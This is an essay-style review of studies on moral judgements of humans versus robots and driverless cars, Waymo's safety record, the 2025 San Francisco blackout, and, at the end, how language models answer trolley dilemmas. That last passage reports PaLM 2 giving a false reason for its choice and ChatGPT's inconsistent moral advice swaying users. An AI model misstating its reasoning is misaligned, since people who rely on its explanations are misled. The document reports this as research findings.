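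Both methods affect the comparison. Averaging in the zeros counts people who thought the question made no sense as if they had said the robot did nothing wrong. But leaving them out removes participants who treat humans and machines differently in a fairly fundamental way. These participants were less common in Japan (18.7% in the second experiment) than in the United States (25.1%).

The two countries also differed on whether the agent may open the chute. Americans would permit the robot and the human to do so about equally often, at 54.8% and 56.8%. In Japan, 50.6% would permit the robot but only 39.7% the human. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this from the work on relational mobility by Awad and colleagues, because a robot doesn't risk losing friends. The results of the switch case supported the prediction less well, since the small gap in Japan was about the same size as the gap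 in the earlier American data.

Patterns of blame were similar in the two countries. Participants blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing, and this difference was, if anything, larger in Japan. Among the Americans alone, it was too small to rule out chance. The difference was clearest among people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. In both countries, these people blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

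By 2025 Malle and his colleagues had run thirteen studies of this kind. According to Chen and Xie, people again applied similar norms to humans and machines but blamed humans less for not acting. The difference in blame is real but small. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, from studies of more than 3,000 Americans.

It also seems to extend to agents who only give advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed a robot that recommended doing nothing much more than a human who gave the same recommendation (5.3 against 3.4 on average). The data were about 70 times more likely if there was a difference in blame than if there was none. The evidence was inconclusive for advisers who recommended acting.

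### Cars, lifeguards and hospitals

Researchers who used scenarios other than the mine often got different results. Mayer, Buchner and Bell (*Humans, machines, and double standards?*, 2023) asked German speakers to judge accidents in which a human driver or an autonomous vehicle can neither brake nor swerve clear. The agent either hits an obstacle, which kills the person in the car, or hits one, two or five pedestrians. Each participant saw 24 such accidents, all with the same kind of agent, and rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

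In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human's actions averaged 3.64 and the vehicle's 3.18. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. The human's average was higher whether the person inside or the pedestrians died, and however many pedestrians there were.

In the second experiment, people rated the human driver about 0.5 points higher than the car, both for sacrificing the person inside and for sacrificing the pedestrians. Their approval of killing the person inside also rose with the number of pedestrians saved, and did so equally for the driver and the car. This suggests that people judge both by the same principle, then rate the car lower by a fixed amount.

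Like critics of the dual-process account, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) worried in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that trolley cases do not separate duty from inaction. People who blame an idle robot may object to its idleness rather than to the four deaths. The researchers therefore used a story without the option of doing nothing. Two drunken people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident.

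In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot about one point more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two drunks. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People who expected robots to maximise the number of survivors should have preferred the robot to save the drunks.

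Two more experiments gave similar results, although in all three the contrast between human and robot only just reached statistical significance. A fourth, which had one motorboater instead of two, found no clear contrast. The pattern reappeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people, which is much better evidence. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, the preference reversed, and people thought worse of the robot for saving the smaller number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm is most prominent in the story.

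Studies in other settings have found exceptions in both directions. Sundvall and colleagues describe a study of nurses in which people judged a robot more negatively than a human for medicating a patient by force, but no more negatively for refusing to. In another study they describe, a pilot or an AI system received an order to launch a missile strike that might kill bystanders, and people blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying.

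Chen and Xie mention two further results, which suggest that people don't apply the same double standard to machines in every situation. Chu and Liu (2023) used cases in which the victim's death is the means of saving the others, as on the footbridge, and found that more people wanted a robot to make the sacrifice than wanted a human to. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found that, when scarce resources had to be shared out, people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. So people apparently want machines to be more willing than humans to sacrifice someone in the first situation, but less willing to maximise benefits in the second.

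Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no double standard. In two studies, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed one party in an interaction, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine.

| Study | Design | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
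| Malle and Scheutz | Mine train; blame for acting or doing nothing | 633, 941 and 423 | Relatively more blame for a mechanical robot that does nothing, in two of three experiments |
| Komatsu and colleagues | Mine train or chute; permissibility and blame | 503, then 1,134 in the main analysis | More blame for a robot that does nothing; norms differ in Japan |
| Mayer and colleagues | Car accident; how justifiable the action was | 360 and 755 | Human always rated more justifiable |
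| Sundvall and colleagues | Rescue at sea; approval of the decision | 3,752 in eight experiments, about 19,000 online | Robot judged more harshly for the worse choice |
| Meier and colleagues | Norms kept or broken; blame | Three studies | No difference by agent |

### Why the results clash

Some of these findings are compatible because the experiments gave the agent different options. The most reliable finding from the mine scenario is that people excuse a human who does nothing. The other two experiments couldn't test this, because Mayer and colleagues made the agent choose between two collisions, and the lifeguard had to rescue somebody.

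The scales differ too. A participant who thinks that no machine should make such decisions may answer "none" when asked how much a robot is to blame, because she blames the company. She may choose "very reprehensible" when asked how justifiable a car's action was, because she thinks the car should never have been deciding. The same opinion can therefore make people look lenient towards machines in one experiment and harsh in the other. Some of the fixed penalty that Mayer and colleagues found could come from answers like hers.

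A human driver, unlike a driverless car, also has his own life at stake. If he hits the obstacle, he sacrifices himself, whereas the car sacrifices its passenger. If he hits the pedestrians, he is trying to survive. People could judge him more favourably for either reason without being prejudiced against machines. A fairer comparison would be between a taxi driver and an automated taxi, each carrying a passenger who is the only occupant at risk.

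The experiments only partly support the idea that people are simply harsher on machines that make what they see as the wrong choice. The lifeguard results fit this idea, as does the 17-point gap among people who thought that opening the chute was permissible. But Mayer and colleagues' participants penalised the car about as much for saving five pedestrians as for killing them, and Meier and colleagues found that people penalised a machine no more than a human for breaking a norm.

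Researchers also disagree about how people judge machines that resemble a person. In the second experiment by Mayer and colleagues, a third group read about a vehicle with a driving system called Alina. The name reduced the gap with the human driver by almost half. In the 2016 drawings, people likewise judged the humanoid robot much like the man. But Sundvall and colleagues found that people were harsher on a lifeguard robot that looked human, and on a drone described as having a human-like capacity for independent decisions. A name, a drawing and a description of a robot's mind may affect people differently, so none of these results supports a general rule about making machines more human.

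Finally, a dilemma can be too easy to reveal a difference in the choices people expect of humans and machines. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff think the type of agent is unlikely to matter in standard cases where most people already favour saving the larger number. In the chute case, which had no such majority, the Japanese participants distinguished between human and robot, but the Americans still did not.

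### Mentioning the programmers

Most of these stories don't mention who made the machine. Chen and Xie tested whether mentioning its makers changes people's judgements. Each of their 1,002 American participants read one of four versions of the mine-train story and answered two yes-or-no questions, about whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should be done. The first version had a repairman, the second a robot, and the third a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. In the fourth, participants judged whether the engineers may and should program the robot to divert the train.

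| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot received identical scores for permissibility. The robot scored slightly higher on "should", but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). These results agree with Malle's thirteen studies and give no sign that people expect different choices from humans and robots, at least in a case like the switch.

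Adding one statement about programmers lowered support by about ten points, which Chen and Xie call a programmer visibility effect. Responses to both questions differed significantly across the four groups (p = 0.034 for permissibility and 0.006 for "should"), and the researchers had registered these tests in advance.

The comparisons between particular groups provide weaker evidence. On permissibility, the programmed robot scored significantly lower than both the plain robot (p = 0.029) and the repairman (p = 0.027), while the results for the engineers were borderline (0.053 and 0.050). On "should", both the programmed robot and the engineers scored clearly lower than the plain robot (0.008 and 0.001), but neither differed significantly from the repairman (0.233 and 0.058). With five comparisons for each question, a cautious reader might ask for p-values below 0.01, and only the two "should"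 results against the plain robot would pass. The results better support the claim that mentioning programmers makes people less willing to have a robot sacrifice someone than the claim that people want programmed robots to behave differently from humans.

Chen and Xie also asked people to explain their answers and used a language model to sort the explanations. The model classed 17.3% as deontological when people judged the plain robot and 26.7% when they judged the engineers. Counting lives was still the most common reason in every group. About 12% of those who read about the programmed robot objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with under 8% for the plain robot. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to people's verdicts.

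Chen and Xie suggest an explanation for the 89 participants who called the diversion impermissible but said it should happen. In a tragic situation, the duty to save lives may outweigh the prohibition on killing without cancelling it, so the best available act is still wrong. They also suggest a psychological version, close to the dual-process account, in which neither process overrides the other.

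These 89 people were spread over the four versions, but the published percentages suggest that more of them judged the robots than the humans. "Should" exceeded "permissible" by 7.6 points for the plain robot and 6.5 for the programmed one, but by only 2.0 for the repairman and 2.4 for the engineers. People may be more willing to say that a robot should do something they wouldn't call permissible than to say the same of a human. Chen and Xie did not test this, and with about 250 people in each group, the pattern could be due to chance.

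People know that cars have manufacturers, so the versions that mention engineers are probably closer to how people would think about a real crash. Participants weren't told whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. People might be more forgiving of a trained system because nobody chose its response to this particular case, or they might judge it more harshly for the same reason.

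### What might explain a difference

Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) reported nine studies in which people objected to machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because they thought machines lack the complete mind that moral decisions require. Dong, You and Li's *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) reported two experiments, with 254 and 269 people, in which participants also preferred to leave moral decisions to human drivers.

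A general aversion to machine decisions would explain the fixed penalty on cars and why a name like Alina reduces it. It explains less well why the penalty appears in some cases and not in others. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that if people were averse to machine decisions as such, they would dislike all of them equally, but people accept a robot nurse that disobeys an order to medicate a patient by force. Perhaps people object to letting a machine decide but still notice when it decides well.

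Sympathy explains the mine-train results better. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine being the repairman, unable to bring himself to kill someone, but find it much harder to imagine making the robot's decision. They therefore excuse him, but not the robot, for doing nothing. An idle robot may also look useless, and people may wonder, as Sundvall and colleagues put it, why anyone gave it the job.

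In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), the physicist César Hidalgo and his colleagues propose a third explanation, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This would explain why a robot gains less than a human from doing nothing, since four people die. But in both of Komatsu's experiments, people blamed a robot less for letting four die than for killing one. If they judged robots by outcomes alone, they would blame it far more for letting four die. Sacrificial dilemmas are also a poor test because the agent gets the result it chose. Accidents would be a better test, since a good intention can lead to a terrible outcome.

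In *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) found that participants preferred a human who was free to decide over an algorithm that strictly applied fairness principles written by humans. A second experiment suggested that participants valued the human's freedom to depart from the principles rather than the fact that the decision-maker was human.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want machines to follow settled rules. One of Chen and Xie's explanations for their own result is similar. They suggest that programming a robot to divert trains turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may reject even if they would accept the exception.

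### Consistency remains untested

None of these experiments varied how consistent the agent was or measured how many accidents people would accept from it. In the mine scenario, each participant judged one decision by one agent, while Mayer and colleagues showed participants opposite choices in identical situations. Alina killed five pedestrians in some scenarios and spared five in others. But the human drivers' choices varied just as much, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether the inconsistency bothered them.

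These results therefore allow one to infer, but do not measure, a difference in how much consistency people require of humans and machines, and the inferences point in different directions. The lifeguard experiments offer some support for such a difference. People seemed to accept either decision from the human but to regard one of the robot's options as right and the other as wrong, which is roughly what one would expect if they allow humans discretion and deny it to machines. In the mine, the pattern was reversed. People blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, and distinguished less between the two choices when the robot made them.

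Indirect evidence suggests that people treat a machine's decision as representative of other machines. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two studies in which participants' moral judgements of one AI assistant spread to similar assistants and to AI systems in general. Their judgements of a human assistant spread to other human assistants but not to all humans. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to worry about one car's bad decision that she doesn't have with one driver's, because other cars may decide the same way. But she might be just as alarmed by a car that made the same bad decision every time.

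Chen and Xie's design lacks a version that would help to separate these possibilities, such as one in which a repairman's company has told him in advance to divert any runaway train towards the smaller number of people. If participants objected to him as much as to the programmed robot, their complaint would be about settling such cases by rule, whereas an objection only to the robot would be about machines.

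## What road records show about dilemmas and safety demands

Every experiment so far began by giving people a dilemma, so none of them shows whether automated vehicles meet such dilemmas on the road. If they never do, there is little point in asking millions of people whom a car should hit.

### Whether trolley cases resemble driving

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the philosophers Nyholm and Smids describe three differences between the trolley problem and a self-driving car's crash. The bystander in the trolley problem decides alone and on the spot, whereas engineers, companies and regulators decide together, in advance, how a car will respond. The trolley problem leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which no manufacturer can ignore. The bystander also knows exactly who will die, while a car can only estimate what is around it and what everyone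 will do next.

Uncertainty weakens the comparison most, just as it limits what a programmer can learn from answers to the Moral Machine. Having many decision-makers affects who has to agree on an answer more than which answer is right.

Himmelreich, who wrote that algorithms become policy, published further objections in 2018. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* summarises them, including his complaint that trolley cases allow only a top-down approach to design, in which somebody chooses a principle and engineers code it. The article adds that a philosopher testing double effect can ignore criminal law, but a company putting cars on the roads of San Francisco or Guangzhou can't.

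De Freitas and colleagues go further in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), arguing that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. In a 2021 article, De Freitas and others instead proposed testing a vehicle's common sense in new driving situations. They argued that we presume a human who passes a driving test has this common sense, but probably shouldn't presume it of a machine.

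Physics may also settle many of these cases. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car will know about either outcome. Braking and steering share the tyres' grip. If a swerve uses 60% of it, 80% is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles ($0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$). A car that could stop from 30 mph by braking in a straight line would still be doing about 13 mph after the same distance if it swerved this way.

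Braking in a straight line is good advice for most emergencies, but it also determines who bears the risk. A fleet that always does this will never swerve into one person on the pavement to save people in the road, however many there are.

Defenders of trolley cases reply that unrealistic cases can still be useful. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a critic has to name a difference between trolley cases and crashes that stops us using verdicts about one to draw conclusions about the other. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments against using the cases, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument".

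The rarity of trolley-style dilemmas is a weaker objection than it sounds. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If a vehicle had to choose between victims once every billion miles, a fully automated US fleet driving that distance would face about 3,200 such choices a year.

Goodall instead replies that ordinary manoeuvres distribute risk too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet often passes cyclists on one side while lorries come towards it on the other. If the vehicles keep to the middle of the lane, they injure four cyclists and one passenger in every million passes. If they move slightly towards the lorries, they injure two cyclists and two passengers. The risk on any single pass is tiny, but whoever chooses the second position is deciding that one more passenger will get hurt so that two fewer cyclists do. Over enough passes, the totals become nearly as predictable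 as the deaths in the switch case.

Goodall's reply shows that programmers can't avoid the moral question, but it doesn't justify the Moral Machine's way of asking it, because choosing a lane position doesn't require knowing whether the cyclist is an executive. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey study, similarly warns that binary trolley problems give people unrealistic expectations of the challenges automated vehicles face.

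### What crash records contain

The most detailed public record comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's published safety data. Over those miles, they were in roughly 180 crashes in which somebody reported an injury.

In 88 of these crashes, one vehicle ran into the back of another. The published totals don't distinguish crashes where the Waymo was in front from crashes where it was behind. Neither situation is much like choosing a victim, because a vehicle in front often has nowhere to go, like Goodall's car at the red light, and a vehicle behind has usually failed to stop in time.

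By July 2026, driverless Waymos had been involved in crashes that caused two deaths and one serious injury. The neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) describes these crashes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. In San Francisco, someone driving at about 98 mph set off a seven-car crash that killed a person in another vehicle and hit an empty Waymo. Another driver, fleeing the police, ran a red light and collided with two cars, one of them a Waymo, before seriously injuring a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. Slotkin says the Waymo was not at fault in any of these crashes, and his accounts don't suggest that it could have chosen who got hurt.

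The closest match to Millar's tunnel problem happened near a school in Southern California in January 2026, when a child ran into the street from behind a parked vehicle. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that the Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its simulation suggested that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators opened an inquiry, but the obvious questions are about speed and braking, because the crash involved no choice between the child's life and a passenger's.

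The best-known failure of a robotaxi also involved no choice between victims. In San Francisco in 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a vehicle operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The vehicle ran her over and failed to detect her underneath. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it is dangerous when someone is under the vehicle.

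Crash records can't show that dilemmas never happen, because they describe the path a vehicle took and not the paths its software rejected. A car that swerved away from a child and scraped a parked van would appear as a minor collision. The mileage is also too low to rule out rare events. If dilemmas occurred once in a billion miles, there would still be a 76% chance of seeing none in 271 million miles. The records show that the harm from robotaxis so far has come from problems other than dilemmas, such as other people's driving and software that misread the situation.

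### How much safer people want the vehicles to be

Most of the public argument about self-driving vehicles concerns how many accidents they may have, and so how much safer than human drivers they must be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people, in different groups, whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human drivers or from machines. They compared the risk levels that equal shares of people accepted from each, and concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable.

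In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan listed overreaction to accidents among the obstacles to adoption. They followed this in 2021 with three preregistered studies of 4,566 participants, which found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving vehicles that did not meet extremely high safety standards. They attributed this reluctance to people's distrust of algorithms and their belief that they drive better than average.

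People's high opinion of their own driving can explain the demand, even if they have no prejudice against machines. Suppose a woman believes that her risk of crashing is half the average. Switching to an automated vehicle that crashes 30% less often than the average driver would, by her estimate, raise her risk by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7 of the average. That gives her a reason to keep driving herself, and the reason is a good one if she is right about her skill.

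Slotkin calls the belief illusory because nearly every driver holds it. But nearly every driver could be safer than the mean. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth, who drives drunk, has eleven, the mean is two crashes, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer. At most half of drivers, however, can be safer than the typical, or median, driver.

A woman's belief that she drives more safely than average is a much weaker reason to keep automated vehicles off the road than to refuse to ride in one. When she crosses a street, her safety depends on other drivers, including drunk ones, so the average driver is the right comparison. Surveys of what people would ride in therefore don't establish what they ought to permit, and a person could reasonably set a higher safety standard for riding in a vehicle than for allowing it on the road.

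The wording of these surveys also matters, because *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that people are highly sensitive to how researchers describe the vehicles' capabilities. So the surveys support the general claim that people demand more of machines better than they support the specific figure of four to five times.

The reaction to a crash in London in June 2026 is one example of the difference outside a survey. After a Waymo hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road, many people on the social network Bluesky treated a photograph of the scene as proof that autonomous cars are dangerous. In the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, O'Malley (2026) reports that a human employee was driving the car manually at the time. Few people would consider one low-speed collision a reason to ban human drivers. However, the reaction came only from people who chose to comment, and some may have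 already disliked the technology.

### What Waymo's figures show

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below for serious-injury crashes and for all injury crashes are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
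|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers start from police reports and give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. They also assume that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and raise the human total to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries don't include this correction.

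Waymo's 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference from human drivers. If the human figure is accurate, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would make Waymo more than six times as safe as the average driver, which would meet the safety demand that Liu and colleagues measured.

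Sober, attentive people in new cars would be harder for Waymo to beat than the human average, which includes drunk drivers. Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober people drive. Its study with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the advantage, but the study doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

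Peer-reviewed research has found similar results. According to Waymo's summary, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles. Slotkin cites this paper as support for the company's own figures, but its authors include Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science. Outside experts reviewed the research, but it is still Waymo's own work and not an independent measurement. Waymo publishes its data, though, so that others can repeat the analysis.

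The figures leave out several things that matter:

- **Freeways.** The comparison covers only surface streets. California has since barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.
- **Fault.** The totals include every crash, whoever caused it.
- **Deaths.** Waymo combines them with serious injuries, because it has too few miles to analyse them separately.
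- **Harm without a collision.** A stopped car counts only if something hits it.

The record also contains little information about other companies. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drove, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Slotkin notes that Tesla and Zoox do not publish the details that Waymo does.

### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

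Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may not reveal a difference. If deaths occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet beats that rate, we need enough miles without a death for this chance to fall to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

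Slotkin puts American road deaths at about 115 a day, or roughly 42,000 a year. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is one death per 76 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 228 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers, and 1.14 billion to show that it was five times as safe.

Waymo's vehicles have driven 271 million miles, and two people have died in crashes that involved them. If no one had died, 228 million miles would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower than the national rate for human drivers. With two deaths, about 480 million miles are needed. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 3.6 deaths in 271 million miles, and they would have two or fewer about 31% of the time by chance.

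If both deaths are left out because Waymo caused neither, the human rate should also leave out deaths in which the driver being counted was blameless. If that halved the human rate, the requirement would double to about 457 million miles, and Waymo would still fall short.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles in crashes. The RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation in 2016, when test fleets were tiny. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes RAND's conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. If nobody else died in a crash with one of its vehicles, it would reach 480 million miles in about another year.

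Some supporters of autonomous vehicles present their introduction as a trolley problem, with a few deaths from the new machines on one track and many from human drivers on the other. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) rejects the analogy. Cities have other options, such as lower speed limits, which Slotkin's own essay describes. Helsinki lowered its limits over several decades and had no road deaths from July 2024 to July 2025.

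### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog.

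A small surge can produce long waits once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 100 vehicles request help every minute and the staff can handle 80. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. Each stopped vehicle may also block others, which need help too.

Waymo (2026) gave its state regulator a more detailed account. Some signals failed around noon, but requests did not greatly exceed normal levels until about 5 p.m. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them unrelated to dark signals. In more than 96% of those stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, somebody had to retrieve it.

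SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles. It also reported, in its account of a March 2026 hearing, that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

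Officials took the stranded cars seriously, though people online joked about them. Nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports. At the March hearing, supervisors criticised the company, and many members of the public spoke against it. Waymo apologised and said it had updated its vehicles to cope better with power cuts.

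### A double standard or a new kind of failure

Slotkin sees the reaction as a double standard. He writes that no Waymo crashed that day and nobody was injured, yet the stalled cars made the news, while the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes with human drivers did not. He compares the videos to a used bandage on a hospital floor, which doesn't harm the patient but makes her doubt the care she can't see.

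He is right that news coverage is a poor guide to danger, but the comparison with 115 deaths is unfair because it sets one company's cars in one city against all driving in the United States. Even if all 829 vehicles had driven at 20 mph for eleven hours, they would have covered less than 200,000 miles. Human taxi drivers covering that distance would almost certainly have killed nobody either.

Slotkin's essay also doesn't mention the ambulance or the fire engines. If the patient waiting for that ambulance had died, the death would not have appeared in Waymo's safety figures. Someone can accept that the vehicles crash far less than human drivers do and still object to a harm those figures don't measure.

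The opposing reading is that the problem was so many vehicles failing for the same reason at the same time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that clearing them may be difficult if the company manages each vehicle as though it were independent of the rest. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the power cut "a shot across the bow" and warned about what would happen in an earthquake.

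An average doesn't show this kind of risk. If 800 human drivers each have a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day, independently of one another, about eight get stuck on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 20. If 800 vehicles share software that stops all of them on one day in 100, the average is also eight a day, but a city can cope with eight stuck vehicles every day much more easily than with 800 at once.

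The reaction to the power cut is weaker evidence of a double standard than the reaction to the London crash. A taxi firm would probably have had an angry hearing too if its drivers had all stopped and waited for instructions from a jammed switchboard. Human drivers do sometimes fail together, causing gridlock when traffic lights go out, and Waymo blames most of that evening's congestion on the outage itself. But a firefighter can shout at a driver to move, while a fire crew blocked by an empty Waymo may have to phone the company, which was slow to answer that evening.

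It is also poor evidence that people want machines to be more consistent. Slotkin writes that the vehicles moved "exactly as they were coded to", and nobody at the hearing needed a more predictable rule about dark signals. Officials wanted cars that could recognise an emergency and get out of the way, which is closer to the common sense that De Freitas and colleagues want to test. The updates for power cuts didn't give the cars that common sense in general. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled again among the crowds at a fireworks display, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

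William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have kept moving if Waymo had let them cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. That would have reduced the danger to people waiting for an ambulance but might have increased it for people crossing those intersections. Waymo had adopted the rule during its early deployment, when a waiting car mostly held up whoever was behind it. When hundreds of cars followed it during the blackout, much of the risk fell on people who were nowhere near a Waymo.

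## How language models answer trolley dilemmas

Waymo's engineers could look up and change the company's rule about dark traffic signals when it caused trouble, but a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such rule about trolleys. It first learns to predict how a text will continue by training on an enormous amount of writing, including many discussions of the trolley problem. Its developer then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, in a stage called fine-tuning. Both stages affect the model's answer to the footbridge case, but usually nobody chose that answer. Researchers can find out whether its verdicts are consistent only by asking it many questions.

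Consistency is easier to test in models than in people. In most of these studies, every question starts a new conversation, so a model can't remember and repeat its last answer or reconsider the case between questions. Its answers can still vary, because models normally pick each word partly at random.

### The first tests

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl describe asking ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in several wordings, two weeks after its release in 2022, and some answers argued for the sacrifice while others argued against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of six such answers and asked them to judge either the switch or the footbridge case. The advice shifted people's judgements in both cases, and in the footbridge case it reversed the majority's judgement.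 The effect was about as strong when people knew the advice came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis includes only the 767 people who correctly recalled the advice and who gave it. People who read advice carefully enough to remember it may also be more easily persuaded by it.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on 50,000 written versions of Moral Machine scenarios, and GPT-4 on 10,000. Like visitors to the Moral Machine website, most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but GPT-4's preferences were stronger than people's. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When asked for a reason, it often answered that its choice would lead to fewer deaths, even when the groups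 were the same size or it had just chosen to sacrifice the larger one.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to such questions can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld. PaLM 2's mistaken reason is still informative because the number of people in each group doesn't depend on the labels.

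### Nineteen models in 107 languages

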